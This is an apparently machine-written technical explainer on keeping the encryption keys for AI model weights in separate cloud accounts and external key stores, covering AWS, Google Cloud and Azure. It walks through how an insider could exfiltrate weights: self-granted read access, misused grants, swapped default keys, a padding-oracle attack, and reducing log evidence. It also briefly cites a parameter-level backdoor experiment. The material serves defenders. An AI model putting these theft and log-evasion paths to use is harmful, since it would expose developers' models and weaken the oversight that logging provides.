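# Keeping the encryption keys for AI model weights in separate cloud accounts and external key stores

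## Weights, accounts and keys: the background

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Developers who use a public cloud, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, can store encrypted weights there and keep the encryption keys elsewhere, whether in a second cloud account with its own administrators, a hardware security module (HSM, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them), or a key manager outside the cloud provider. This is meant to prevent someone who breaks into the storage from getting the model. Whether it does depends mainly on whose permission the cloud checks before decrypting and where the identity allowed to decrypt is located.

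### What a weight file is

A weight file is a long list of numbers, with labels showing which part of the model each block belongs to. It does nothing until separate software loads the numbers into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips and carries out the multiplications and additions that produce, in a language model, the next piece of text. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* refers to billions of these numbers per model, and the largest models have more than a trillion.

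A thief who has a model's weights needs little to run it besides computers and knowledge of its architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. RAND (2024) notes that the structure of the weights may itself reveal the architecture. The developer has already paid for the expensive part, training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts that cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for leading closed models.

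Encryption is an obvious defense for model weights because one set of files holds so much value. A developer's other secrets are more scattered, so one key cannot protect them all. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights with techniques and design know-how, which sit in source code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some of this knowledge can be passed on in a brief conversation.

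### Why a copy is hard to take back

Stolen model weights keep working, unlike a stolen password, which its owner can change. Once a thief has the weights in readable form, changing the encryption key protects only the copy that the developer still has. The theft may also go unnoticed because, as SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024, an intruder can copy the file without altering the original.

The closest evidence on whether weights can be recalled once they are out comes from models whose developers published them on purpose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, hosting sites can take such a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again elsewhere. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), warn that whoever holds the weights can change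 or remove the model's safety behavior, and that a provider can no longer enforce its own safeguards everywhere. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, raises the same concern about theft, since an adversary could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale. A stolen closed model would probably be worse than a published one, because its developer never prepared it for release.

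It is hard to tell how often model weights are stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leading model, arguably two, that "irreversibly leaked", and the press reports behind that count concern models from Meta and Mistral. In autumn 2026, Reuters reporter Alper wrote of only a few known cases of stolen weights in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. She was covering letters in which the US congressman Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights. His need to ask suggests that outsiders can see little of this activity. The small number of public cases is weak evidence that weights are safe, because a thief can copy them and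 leave the original file untouched.

### Why the files cannot stay locked away

The chips that run a model need its weights in memory in readable form. A popular model also runs as many identical copies at once, called replicas, because one copy cannot serve every user. Each replica reads all the weights again whenever it starts, restarts after a fault or moves to another machine. The developer therefore cannot protect a model in daily use like an archive of old contracts, by encrypting it and keeping the key in a safe that takes two people to open.

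Any key scheme therefore has to let machines decrypt the weights automatically and at any hour, with no person watching. The hard part is letting only those machines do so.

### Accounts, roles and administrators

A public cloud uses accounts to group and isolate a customer's resources. "Account" is the AWS term, and the equivalent is a project in Google Cloud and a subscription in Azure. (An Azure "storage account" is smaller and holds files inside a subscription.) According to AWS, an account contains everything the customer creates in it and acts as a security boundary around those resources. Nobody in one account can reach anything in another unless the customer explicitly allows it. A company can own hundreds of accounts, and AWS recommends using several, partly because this can contain malicious activity within one account.

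An account contains identities, chiefly users and roles. A user normally represents one person or program and has lasting credentials. A role is an identity that a person, a machine or a cloud service takes on for a limited time. New users and roles have no permissions, as AWS's *Identity and Access Management* explains. An administrator grants permissions by attaching policies, which are short documents that list which actions an identity may perform, on which resources and under which conditions.

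The administrators are the weak point of this scheme because they write the policies. *An AWS Administrator Identity Crisis* (2024), by the security company SpecterOps, defines an administrator broadly as an identity with no limits on what it can do within its account. It distinguishes identities that already have this power from those that could get it by modifying something first. An employee whose only unusual right is to edit the policies of roles may be able to use it to gain the other rights, even if their place on an organization chart doesn't suggest it.

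According to AWS's *Example policies for administering IAM resources*, a user with full access to the permission system can grant unlimited permissions to themselves or others, and can create new identities with full access to every resource in the account. The ready-made policy AdministratorAccess, described in AWS's *Amazon managed policies for job functions*, likewise combines full access with the right to delegate it. Withholding permission to read the weight files from an administrator therefore offers little protection, because they can grant it to themselves.

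Securosis' *Implementing Security Invariants in an AWS Management Account* describes two limits that can apply even to administrators: a service control policy, which caps what anyone in an account can do, and a permission boundary, which caps a single user or role. AWS's *Restrict administrative privileges* recommends boundaries and guardrails across accounts for this purpose. A service control policy is set from the organization's management account, which sits above the other accounts, and an administrator in one of those accounts cannot edit it. The policy does not apply to the management account itself. A permission boundary is set inside the account, so it holds only as long as the administrator lacks the right to remove it.

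A limit on an administrator is useful if it is set somewhere that administrator cannot change it. The argument for keeping keys in a different account is based on the same idea.

### Keys in two layers

Encryption turns readable data, the plaintext, into ciphertext, which looks like random noise. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. For the common cipher AES-256, the key is a random number 256 bits (32 bytes) long, and no computer could try all the possible values. Once a model is encrypted, the developer has to guard a 32-byte key instead of terabytes of weights, and can store the encrypted weights in a place they trust less.

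Cloud providers normally use two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the weight file itself. A root key encrypts the data key, and the storage service then keeps the encrypted data key next to the file, where it is harmless to anyone who cannot use the root key. AWS calls the practice envelope encryption. (AWS also has a "root user", the first login of a new account, which has nothing to do with root keys.)

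The root key stays in a key management service (KMS), a cloud service that uses root keys on request without releasing them. An authorized caller can ask the KMS to decrypt a data key and receives only that data key. This arrangement is practical because the KMS processes a few dozen bytes per file instead of terabytes of data. It also gives the customer one place to decide who may decrypt, log each use, and disable the root key.

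A root key in a cloud KMS is a resource that belongs to an account. If the same account holds the weight files, an administrator who can grant access to the files can usually grant access to the key too.

### The example: one model, three accounts

For example, a model with 1 trillion parameters (another word for weights), stored at 2 bytes each, occupies 2 terabytes (TB). Suppose the developer splits the model into 2,000 files of 1 gigabyte (GB) each and runs 100 replicas. If every replica reads every file once, starting the whole fleet takes 200,000 file reads and moves 200 TB. If each file has its own data key, there are 2,000 data keys, totaling 64 kilobytes, and a single root key above them.

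The developer divides the work among three accounts:

| Account | What it contains | Who runs it | What the attacker controls at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights account | The 2,000 encrypted files, with their encrypted data keys | Storage administrators | Everything |
| Key account | The root key | A different group of administrators | Nothing |
| Serving account | The machines that run the 100 replicas | The team that operates the model | Nothing |

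The serving account must obtain decrypted weights because the product cannot run without them. The weights account only stores and delivers files, so it does not need the decrypted weights. The key account stores no model data.

Suppose an attacker administers the weights account but, at first, nothing else. They may be a rogue administrator, or they may have tricked an administrator out of a password or found a credential in leaked code. Within that account they can create users and roles, rewrite policies, and read, copy, overwrite or delete whatever the account's own permissions govern. They start with no access to the key account, the serving account or the management account above all three, and no help from inside the cloud provider, but a real intruder will use the weights account to look for a way into the others. Does keeping the root key in the key account protect the weights from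 this attacker?

Attackers' goals differ, but the worst outcome for the developer is that an attacker obtains all 2,000 files in plaintext. A single file holds only 0.05 percent of the model and will not run alone. Copying the full set at 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes and might not stand out, because 2,000 extra reads are only 1 percent of the number the fleet generates when it starts.

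Stealing ciphertext is less useful to an attacker than stealing plaintext, and it is not always possible. Under client-side encryption, the storage service only ever has ciphertext and the reader decrypts it, so an attacker who can read the files gets ciphertext. Under server-side encryption, the storage service decrypts each file before sending it, so an ordinary read returns either plaintext or an error message. Ciphertext is unreadable without the root key, but an attacker who stores the 2,000 files with their encrypted data keys can decrypt them if they gain the use of the root key a year later.

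The attacker may also want to delete the files, or encrypt them again under their own key and demand money. Neither requires reading the weights, so keeping the root key in another account does not prevent deletion, and the developer has to rely on backups and deletion locks. Replicas that have already loaded the model can keep running from memory, but a replica that restarts needs to load the files again.

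Covert tampering with the weights is a separate problem. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters. To detect tampering, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures, which let the recipient check that a file is the one its developer published, largely regardless of who holds the decryption key.

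### What ordinary encryption at rest covers

Most weight files in a public cloud are already encrypted. Since 5 January 2023, AWS has automatically encrypted every new file in S3, its main storage service, at no extra charge and by default with keys that S3 manages. This is encryption at rest, which means the data is encrypted while stored on disk. It protects the data if someone steals a drive from the data center or finds a discarded drive that was never wiped, because that person doesn't have the key.

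An attacker in the weights account can give themselves permission to read the files and request them from S3, without access to the underlying disks. S3 decrypts the files and returns plaintext, as it would for any authorized reader, because its default keys require no separate permission to decrypt.

If the developer chooses KMS encryption without naming a key, AWS creates the key for the 2,000 files in the weights account, where the attacker has access. To avoid this, the developer has to create a root key in the key account and name it explicitly in the settings. Even then, this stops the attacker only if decryption requires a permission that the weights account cannot grant.

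## How a stored weight file is decrypted, and whose permission is checked

The three large clouds all use layered keys, but they check different identities before decrypting a data key. AWS checks the identity of whoever requested the file. Google Cloud and Azure normally check the identity of their own storage service, which the developer has already authorized.

### Writing and reading one file

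The developer in the example stores a 1 GB weight file, one of 2,000, in Amazon S3 under a root key in the key account. In S3, a file is called an object and its container a bucket. Wrapping a key means encrypting it with another key, and unwrapping it means decrypting it.

An upload follows these steps, according to AWS:

1. The uploader sends the file to S3 over an encrypted connection. The plaintext now exists on the uploader's machine and inside S3.
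2. S3 requests a data key from the KMS, which generates one, wraps it with the root key and returns two versions, one in plaintext and one wrapped.
3. S3 encrypts the file with the plaintext data key and removes that key from memory as soon as possible.
4. S3 stores the ciphertext and puts the wrapped data key in the file's metadata. The stored copy contains neither plaintext weights nor a plaintext key.

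Reading the file reverses this:

1. A machine in the serving account requests the file from S3.
2. S3 sends the wrapped data key to the KMS in a decryption request.
3. The KMS unwraps it with the root key and returns the plaintext data key to S3.
4. S3 decrypts the file, again removes the data key from memory as soon as possible, and sends the plaintext weights to the machine over an encrypted connection.

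S3 encrypts and decrypts the weights without sending them to the KMS or giving a key to the machine that requested the file. The plaintext data key and the plaintext weights are together only in S3's memory, for about as long as each operation takes. AWS runs S3, and an administrator of the weights account cannot read that memory, so the attacker in the example has to get S3 to decrypt the files.

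S3 also sends the KMS a label called the encryption context with each request. By default, this is the file's Amazon Resource Name (ARN), its full name within AWS. The label is not secret, but the KMS binds it cryptographically to the wrapped data key, and decryption fails unless S3 supplies the same label. The label also appears in CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests, so the key administrators can see which file each use of the root key was for.

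### On AWS, the reader needs permission to use the key

When S3 calls the KMS, it passes on the identity and permissions of whoever requested the file. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) illustrates this with a role named data-reader, which requests a file from S3 without contacting the KMS directly. S3 checks that data-reader may read the file, then sends the KMS a decryption request on the role's behalf. The KMS checks that the same role may use the key. The download succeeds only if the role passes both checks.

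A common support problem confirms that S3 passes the reader's identity along with its request to KMS. Some companies restrict a role so that it works only from certain network addresses. AWS's *How do I resolve Access Denied errors* explains that such a role may be unable to download a file encrypted under a KMS key, because the restriction can also block the call that S3 makes to KMS on the role's behalf.

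If the attacker creates a role in the weights account and lets it read all 2,000 files, the role passes S3's check, because the weights account controls access to its own files. The role then fails the KMS's check, because it has no permission to use a root key in the key account, and S3 returns an error instead of the weights. The attacker cannot fix this from within the weights account unless the key policy (the document attached to an AWS root key that sets who may use it) already lets that account's roles use the key.

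To read the weights, a role in the serving account needs `s3:GetObject`, the permission to read a file, and `kms:Decrypt`, the permission to decrypt with the root key. AWS notes that the bucket policy must also grant the role access, because the role and the files are in different accounts. The weights account therefore helps control who may read the files, but it can't grant that access alone.

Uploading requires a different permission, `kms:GenerateDataKey`. A role with only this permission can add encrypted files but cannot read them back, which suits a training team that should not need to download finished models. But if the team uploads a file in parts, as is common for large files, S3 has to decrypt the parts before it can assemble them. The uploader then needs `kms:Decrypt` as well, according to AWS's *Why can't I upload a large file to Amazon S3*, so a thief could also decrypt weights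 from the training system. A 1 GB file avoids this problem because the team can upload it in a single request.

### On Google Cloud and Azure, the storage service needs it

Google Cloud Storage uses the root key under its own identity, called a service agent. Each Google Cloud project has a service agent, and the key administrators give it permission to encrypt and decrypt with the root key. According to Google Cloud's *Use customer-managed encryption keys*, the key can be in a different project from the files, so the developer can reproduce the separation between key account and weights account. The reader needs only `storage.objects.get`, a permission on the file. The service agent decrypts the file automatically when a request comes in, and Google Cloud says readers access it "as they normally would".

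This removes the obstacle the attacker met on AWS. An administrator of the weights project can grant themselves `storage.objects.get` and request the 2,000 files. The service agent has permission to use the root key, so Cloud Storage returns plaintext, even though the key is in another project with different administrators. Those administrators can still withdraw the service agent's permission, but this locks out every reader at once, including the replicas. Their log of key use is also less informative than on AWS, because it records the service agent as the caller, whoever the reader was.

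For ordinary reads of a file encrypted with a customer-managed key, Google Cloud checks whether the Cloud Storage service agent has permission to use the key, not whether the reader does. In *Hidden Risk in the Default Roles of Google-Managed Service Accounts*, the security company Tenable recommends customer-managed keys as an easy way to keep identities without decrypt permission out of a bucket. That would be sound advice for Amazon S3, but it does not work for ordinary reads on Google Cloud. A developer posting as irivai on a Google Cloud forum described deliberately leaving the service agent without sufficient permission on the key and trying to use their own service account instead. The request failed with a message to authorize the Cloud Storage service account, and a reply confirmed that the service agent is the identity that needs the permission.

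According to Google's documentation on customer-managed encryption keys, the service agent handles encryption and decryption so that people can use their files without extra effort. A company can switch to its own keys without changing the permissions of every employee and program that reads a file. This is a weakness for a developer who wants to keep storage administrators away from the weights, because an administrator who can read the file doesn't need separate permission to use the key.

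Azure also uses a service identity to access the key, and it adds another layer of keys. The root key, held in Azure Key Vault (Microsoft's key management service) or its HSM version, wraps an account encryption key, which protects the data in the whole storage account. Microsoft's *Customer-managed keys for Azure Storage encryption* describes how a Key Vault administrator gives permission to a managed identity, an Azure identity for software whose credentials Azure manages. Azure Storage then uses that identity to unwrap the account encryption key when someone reads or writes a file. The identity needs permission to look up the root key and to wrap and unwrap with it, but whoever reads the file does not.

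Microsoft allows the key vault to be in a different subscription from the weights, or even in a different tenant, the directory of identities that normally corresponds to a whole organization. As on Google Cloud, this separation does not stop an attacker who can give themselves permission to read files in the weights account, because reading a file does not require permission on the key. Cribl, whose software stores logs in its customers' Azure storage accounts, tells them they can turn on their own keys at any time without reconfiguring its product. If readers needed permission on the key, Cribl's software would need a new permission when a customer did this.

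Google and Microsoft also let the reader send an encryption key with the request. Google calls this a customer-supplied encryption key. Microsoft's *Determine which Azure Storage encryption key model is in use* describes an equivalent for some file operations, in which the key in the request overrides the storage account's key. The storage service still decrypts the file and handles the plaintext, but an attacker who has permission on the files and lacks the key cannot read them. The developer has to deliver the key to every replica, for instance by keeping a wrapped copy that each replica unwraps with the root key.

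### Disk volumes on AWS

A developer may also copy the weights to a disk volume that appears to a machine as an ordinary drive, such as one in AWS's Elastic Block Store (EBS). One data key encrypts the whole EBS volume, and permission is checked when someone attaches the volume to a machine.

AWS generates a separate data key for each new volume and stores it, wrapped, with the volume. A person or program attaches the volume with the `AttachVolume` command. According to AWS's *Putting the pieces together*, the KMS unwraps the data key only if the identity behind that command also has permission to decrypt with the root key. AWS can use the root key this way only when a customer has recently authorized it, so unlike a Google service agent, it has no standing permission.

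Unlike in S3, the plaintext data key goes to a card in the physical server, part of the hardware that AWS calls Nitro. Before sending the key, the KMS encrypts it again with the server's public key, and only the card has the matching private key. The card keeps the plaintext data key in its memory while the volume is attached, and encrypts and decrypts everything that passes between the machine and the disk. The developer's machine never receives the data key, and the disk servers hold only ciphertext.

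After that, the software on the machine can read the weights with no further key check, and so can a thief who takes over the machine. AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* notes that even disabling the root key has no immediate effect on a volume that is already attached, a problem discussed in a later section.

The machine also has two identities. AWS gives it a special role that it uses only for encrypted disks and disk images, and AWS's *Requirements for Amazon EBS encryption* states that customers cannot access that role's credentials. A program on the machine that reads a weight file from S3 uses the machine's ordinary role, or other credentials that the developer has set up there. An intruder on the machine would want the credentials used to read from S3, because they also work for files that are not yet on its disk.

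### Client-side encryption

On any cloud, a developer can encrypt the weights before uploading them, so that every reader must request the key. The uploader's machine obtains a data key, encrypts the 1 GB file with it, and uploads the ciphertext with the wrapped data key. To read the file, a serving machine downloads both, sends the wrapped key to the KMS for unwrapping under its own identity, and decrypts the file in memory. The storage service never needs the data key, so its identity needs no permission on the root key.

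The attacker in the example can then copy only ciphertext and wrapped keys. The developer can limit permission on the root key to the serving account and, where necessary, the uploader. This protection no longer depends on how Google Cloud or Azure calls the key for ordinary reads. Server-side encryption can stay on, but the storage service only adds and removes an outer layer of encryption around data that is already ciphertext.

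Microsoft's *Explore Azure Storage security features* describes libraries for .NET, Java and Python that encrypt files before upload and decrypt them during download. During an upload, the library wraps a newly generated data key with a root key that the developer specifies. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on the subject explains that a program downloading a file must supply a key resolver, which finds the right root key.

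The developer's own software now has to implement the cryptography correctly, and Microsoft's experience suggests that this is not easy. Version 1 of its libraries used cipher block chaining (CBC). Microsoft later disclosed that an attacker could decrypt files without the key if they had write access to the files and could observe whether decryption failed. The attacker would alter the ciphertext slightly, check for an error, and repeat this 128 times for each byte of plaintext.

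The attacker in the example has write access to the weight files, which meets half of the condition. They might learn of decryption failures indirectly, for instance if a replica downloads the file again after each one. The attack would still be very slow for model weights. A 1 GB file would take 128 billion attempts, or about four years at 1,000 attempts per second, and there are 2,000 files. The attack is a more realistic danger to a password in a short configuration file. Microsoft called the combination of conditions rare, but it moved version 2 of the libraries to AES-GCM, which lets the reader detect and reject altered ciphertext.

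AES-GCM limits how much data a program can encrypt as one message. It numbers the 16-byte blocks of a message with a 32-bit counter, which has 2<sup>32</sup> possible values:

2<sup>32</sup> × 16 bytes = 2<sup>36</sup> bytes = 64 GiB, or about 69 GB

The exact limit is a few bytes lower, because the method reserves some counter values. If the counter started over within a message, the cipher would mask two blocks with the same random-looking bits, and comparing the encrypted blocks would reveal information about the plaintext. A developer therefore has to split the 2 TB model into at least 30 messages.

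Making the pieces smaller than this has advantages. The reader cannot confirm that a message is genuine until it has checked the authentication tag, a short value computed over the whole message. With 1 GB files, it has to hold back only 1 GB at a time until the check is done. Smaller files also let a machine download many in parallel and retry only the ones that fail.

One data key can encrypt all 2,000 files of the split model if each file has its own nonce, a number that must never be used twice with the same key. The file numbers can serve as nonces, as long as the numbering does not restart when the developer encrypts a new version of the model with the same key. Anyone who obtains the data key can decrypt every file. Separate keys would not stop a thief who controls a replica, because a replica needs all 2,000 files and the thief could use it to collect all 2,000 keys.

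### How many key calls a model needs

The choice of data keys greatly affects how often the replicas depend on the KMS. With ordinary KMS encryption, S3 calls the KMS for every request for a file, according to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*. A replica that reads each of its 2,000 files in one request therefore causes 2,000 KMS calls, and 100 replicas cause 200,000.

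Programs often fetch a large file in pieces, called ranges, to speed up the download. With 16 MB ranges, each replica needs 125,000 requests to download the 2 TB model. The fleet then causes 12.5 million key calls, although it still downloads 200 TB and repeatedly unwraps the same 2,000 data keys.

| How the replicas load the model | Key calls per replica | Key calls for 100 replicas |
|---|---|---|
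| From S3, one read per file | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| From S3, in ranges of 16 MB | 125,000 | 12.5 million |
| Client-side encryption, one data key per file | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Client-side encryption, one data key for the model | 1 | 100 |
| From an encrypted AWS volume, one per replica | 1 | 100 |

The figures for client-side encryption assume that each replica keeps an unwrapped data key in memory until it finishes loading. The figure for volumes includes only the unwrapping when AWS attaches the volume, not the calls to create the volume and authorize its use.

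If the whole fleet restarts within ten minutes, 200,000 calls average about 330 per second, and 12.5 million average about 21,000. These rates can hit the limits of the service that holds the root key, especially if that service is outside the cloud provider. With one client-side data key for the model, the fleet makes one call every six seconds.

The S3 figures do not apply to the other clouds. On Azure, the root key wraps a key for the whole storage account, so there is no separate key to unwrap for each weight file. On Google Cloud, reads do not count against the customer's quota for key operations if the root key is an ordinary software key. If the root key is in an HSM or an external key manager, reads count against the quota of the project that contains the key.

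Making fewer KMS calls also leaves less evidence of a theft in the log. If a thief took over a role with permission to decrypt the 2,000 files and read them from S3, the KMS log would gain at least 2,000 entries, each naming a file. If a single client-side data key encrypted all the files, the same theft might add only one entry among a hundred.

### S3 Bucket Keys

The S3 Bucket Keys option reduces the number of calls to the KMS without client-side encryption. When a developer turns it on, the KMS generates a short-lived key for the bucket, which sits between the root key and the data keys. S3 keeps this bucket-level key for a limited time and uses it to create the data keys for new files. When someone reads those files, S3 can use the bucket-level key it already has instead of calling the KMS for each one.

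AWS says a bucket-level key can cut the cost of KMS requests by up to 99 percent. If the number of calls fell by as much, the 200,000 calls in the example would drop to 2,000, and the 12.5 million to 125,000. The actual saving depends on the number of different requesters, the timing of their requests and how far apart in age the files are. S3 fetches the bucket-level key at least once for each requester, and treats callers with different roles as different requesters. A group of 100 replicas therefore counts as one requester if they share a role, but needs at least 100 fetches if each has its own.

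The attacker does not get around the permission check this way, because a new role in the weights account is a new requester. S3 has to call the KMS for it, and the KMS refuses the role as before. However, the developer gives up some control over requesters that have already passed the check. AWS states that later requests that use the bucket-level key are not checked against the key policy. If the key administrators remove a role's permission, the role may therefore still be able to read files until S3 discards the key.

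The KMS log also gets fewer entries, and their encryption context is the ARN of the bucket instead of the ARN of the file. A thief who uses a stolen role to read all 2,000 files might leave one KMS entry that names only the bucket, or none if the fleet has just used the same role. S3 can log the file requests, but an attacker with administrator access to the weights account may be able to turn that logging off.

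The new encryption context also affects permissions. Some developers write policies that let a role use the root key only for files with certain ARNs. These policies stop working for files under a Bucket Key, because the KMS no longer receives the file's ARN. A developer who keeps several models in one bucket can then no longer use the encryption context to let a role decrypt only one of them. If each model has its own bucket, the developer can do this again, and the bucket's name in the log at least shows which model someone read.

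Turning on Bucket Keys does not change the files already in the bucket. To bring the 2,000 existing weight files under a Bucket Key, the developer has to copy them, and S3 decrypts each one and encrypts it again. The role that makes the copies needs permission to decrypt with the root key, so for a short time one more role can read the entire model.

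## Granting key use across accounts

When a role in one AWS account uses a root key in another, both accounts have to allow it. The key account does this in the key policy, and the caller's account does it in an identity policy, which an administrator attaches to a user or role. The attacker in the example can write any identity policy in the weights account, so the key policy stops them only if it gives that account no permissions it can delegate to its users and roles.

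### Both accounts have to agree

AWS's *Allowing users in other accounts to use a KMS key* explains that the key policy sets who may be given access to a key, and the identity policy gives them that access. In the example, even if the key policy lets the serving account's `model-loader` role decrypt, the role cannot load a file until an administrator of that account gives it `kms:Decrypt` for the key. The bucket policy must also allow the role to read the file, so each of the three accounts has a policy that can block the read.

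The rule is looser inside a single account. AWS's *KMS key access and permissions* explains that a key policy alone can let an identity in the same account use the key, or it can leave the decision to the account's identity policies, as the simplest default does. AWS's *Default key policy* shows that when a program creates a key without supplying a policy, the key gets a single statement that gives the owning account every permission on it. The account's administrators can then pass those permissions to anyone in the account. If the developer leaves the statement out, even the administrators have no automatic right to the key, which is unusual for an AWS resource.

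The caller's account has to agree to receive permission to use another account's key because AWS treats this as a question of whether the caller should trust that key. AWS warns that malicious users may offer their keys to strangers to learn about the strangers' accounts.

For model weights, a stranger's key could do more damage. The bucket's default encryption key is set in the weights account, so the attacker can change it to a key in their own account. If the training team then uploads a new model without naming a key, and its identity policy doesn't restrict which keys it can use, S3 encrypts the model under the attacker's key and the attacker can read it. The team can prevent this by listing only the developer's root key in the identity policy and naming that key in every upload.

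A role in another account can be allowed to encrypt, decrypt, look up basic facts about a key and manage grants (separate permissions explained below). Other operations never work from outside, even if both accounts allow them. AWS rejects any attempt to schedule the key's deletion from another account, and its list of cross-account operations does not include changing the key policy. To do either, an outsider must first gain access to an identity inside the key account.

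The developer also needs a key whose policy they can edit. AWS creates AWS managed keys for its customers, but states that customers cannot share them across accounts. For instance, AWS's example policy for the managed key for disk volumes lets every identity in a single account use the key, but only through the disk service.

A newer way to share a key with another account is through AWS Resource Access Manager. The service adds a second key policy alongside the ordinary one, and AWS evaluates the two together. Anyone who reviews only the ordinary policy may therefore miss an account that can use the key. The second policy can only allow actions, and a denial in the ordinary policy overrides it. The other account still needs its own identity policy to use the key.

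### A key policy for the example

Suppose the training team works in a fourth account and uploads finished models with a role called `weight-uploader`. The replicas use `model-loader`, and the key administrators use a role called `key-admin` in the key account. The policy on the root key could then have four statements:

| Effect | Who | Operations | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | `key-admin` | View the key, change its policy, enable and disable it, list and revoke grants | None |
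| Allow | `weight-uploader` | `kms:GenerateDataKey` | Through S3, for files in the weights bucket, from the developer's organization |
| Allow | `model-loader` | `kms:Decrypt` | Through S3, for files in the weights bucket, from the developer's organization |
| Deny | Everyone | `kms:Decrypt` and `kms:ReEncryptFrom` | Unless the caller is `model-loader` |

The `key-admin` role has no permission to encrypt or decrypt. The policy statement that the AWS console writes for key administrators also omits those permissions, but AWS warns that administrators who can change the key policy or create grants can give themselves the permissions they lack. The example therefore withholds the right to create grants. Someone must still be able to change the policy, because the developer will need to add and remove roles.

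An administrator of the key account thus cannot decrypt under the current policy but could rewrite it to allow decryption. The separation forces them to make this visible change first, and a colleague or an automatic alert can catch it. Preventing the change requires a restriction set outside the account.

The example also leaves out the default statement that gives the key account full access to its own key. AWS warns that if a policy names a single user and someone deletes that user, nobody can manage the key until the customer contacts AWS Support. Deleting `key-admin` could cause the same problem. The developer can avoid it by giving the account as a whole the same management permissions as `key-admin`. This weakens security only slightly, because a person who controls the roles in the key account could already take on `key-admin`.

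To upload weights, the training team needs only `kms:GenerateDataKey`, as long as it sends each file in a single request. The developer has to write the policy statement for this permission by hand, because the console's standard statement for key users also allows encrypting, decrypting and re-encrypting.

Permission to re-encrypt deserves as much caution as permission to decrypt. Re-encryption takes a data key wrapped with one root key and wraps it with another, without showing the caller the plaintext. Someone with a wrapped data key and permission to re-encrypt from the developer's root key could rewrap the data key with their own root key, then unwrap it. This matters mainly under client-side encryption, where an attacker can usually copy the wrapped keys along with the files.

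**The replicas.** In the policy language of AWS, the statement for the serving role looks like this:

```
{
  "Sid": "ServingRoleDecryptsWeights",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::333333333333:role/model-loader"},
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "kms:ViaService": "s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com",
      "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-abcd123456"
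    },
    "StringLike": {
      "kms:EncryptionContext:aws:s3:arn": "arn:aws:s3:::example-weights/*"
    }
  }
}
```

The 12-digit number is the serving account. The asterisk after "Resource" is harmless here because a key policy applies only to the key it is attached to. In an identity policy, the same asterisk would cover every key.

The `kms:ViaService` condition restricts the role to requests that reach the KMS through S3 in one region. Someone who steals the role's credentials cannot send a wrapped data key directly to the KMS, but they can still request the files from S3. A developer who uses client-side encryption has to drop this condition because the replicas call the KMS directly.

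The encryption context, the label that S3 sends with each request, limits the permission to files in one bucket. `model-loader` cannot decrypt any other data that the same root key protects. With client-side encryption, the developer's software sets the label, which could be the model's name and version. If the developer turns on S3 Bucket Keys, the condition has to match the bucket's ARN, without the slash and asterisk.

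This condition is easy to get wrong. The AWS operator `ForAllValues`, which compares lists, is useful in some other policies, but on an encryption context it would also allow requests that carry no label. AWS now returns an error when someone tries to save such a policy.

The organization condition, `aws:PrincipalOrgID`, accepts only callers whose account belongs to the developer's organization. AWS's *Allow organizations and OUs to use a KMS key* recommends it for sharing encrypted disk images with many accounts at once. It adds less here because the statement already names a single role. But if the serving account left the organization, for instance after the sale of a business unit, the role would automatically lose access to the key.

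The last statement in the key policy denies decryption to every caller except `model-loader`. It identifies the role with `aws:PrincipalArn`, a condition on the caller's name that AWS supports in key policies. Nobody else currently has permission to decrypt, but someone could add another reader by mistake through a second key policy or a grant. The denial overrides both, so the KMS would still reject that reader's requests.

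Because of this strictness, a developer who loads weights from encrypted disk volumes would have to add exceptions for the special role that AWS uses to unlock the volumes.

### Grants

A grant is a permission attached to a key but kept separate from the key's policy. It specifies one key, one recipient and a set of operations, and it can allow access but not deny it. AWS services routinely use grants, for example to unlock a disk on behalf of the person who attached it. Grants are also useful for temporary access, because the key administrators can delete them without editing the policy.

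AWS's *Creating grants* gives an example of a grant that lets a role decrypt only if the request includes a particular encryption context. The developer could issue a similar grant to a safety team that needs one model for a week. Under client-side encryption, one grant could cover the whole model if all 2,000 files share an encryption context. With server-side encryption and no Bucket Key, the safety team would need 2,000 grants, because each file has its own encryption context and a grant matches contexts exactly.

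The right to create grants is powerful, and AWS compares it to the right to change the key policy. Someone who has `kms:CreateGrant` from a policy can grant others permission for operations that they cannot perform themselves, and the recipient can be in a different account or organization. But someone who received the right through another grant can pass on only what that grant contains.

If the key policy gives the storage administrators `kms:CreateGrant` so that they can work with encrypted disks, but lacks the refusal in the last statement, the attacker can create a grant that lets a role in their own private account decrypt. They then attach the necessary identity policy there, allow the role to read the bucket, and download the model. The key policy has not changed, so a reviewer who reads only it finds nothing wrong. The grant appears in a separate list, which the key administrators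 have to request.

AWS's *Controlling access to grants* (2025) lists several conditions that make the right to create grants safer. A policy can limit who receives new grants, which operations they contain, or which constraints they must carry. It can also allow a person to create grants only through an AWS service acting on their behalf, which AWS's *Share the KMS key used to encrypt a shared Amazon EBS snapshot* recommends instead of full access.

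Deleting a grant usually takes effect within seconds, but AWS says it can take several minutes. If it takes five minutes, a thief copying the model at 10 gigabits per second could get another 375 GB.

### Mistakes that give the key back to the attacker

The most damaging mistake is to name the whole weights account in the key policy. The entry ends in `:root`, which stands for the account and its administrators, not just the root user. The administrators can then give the permission to any user or role in the account. The attacker writes an identity policy that lets their own role use the key, then reads the 2,000 files as if the key were in the weights account.

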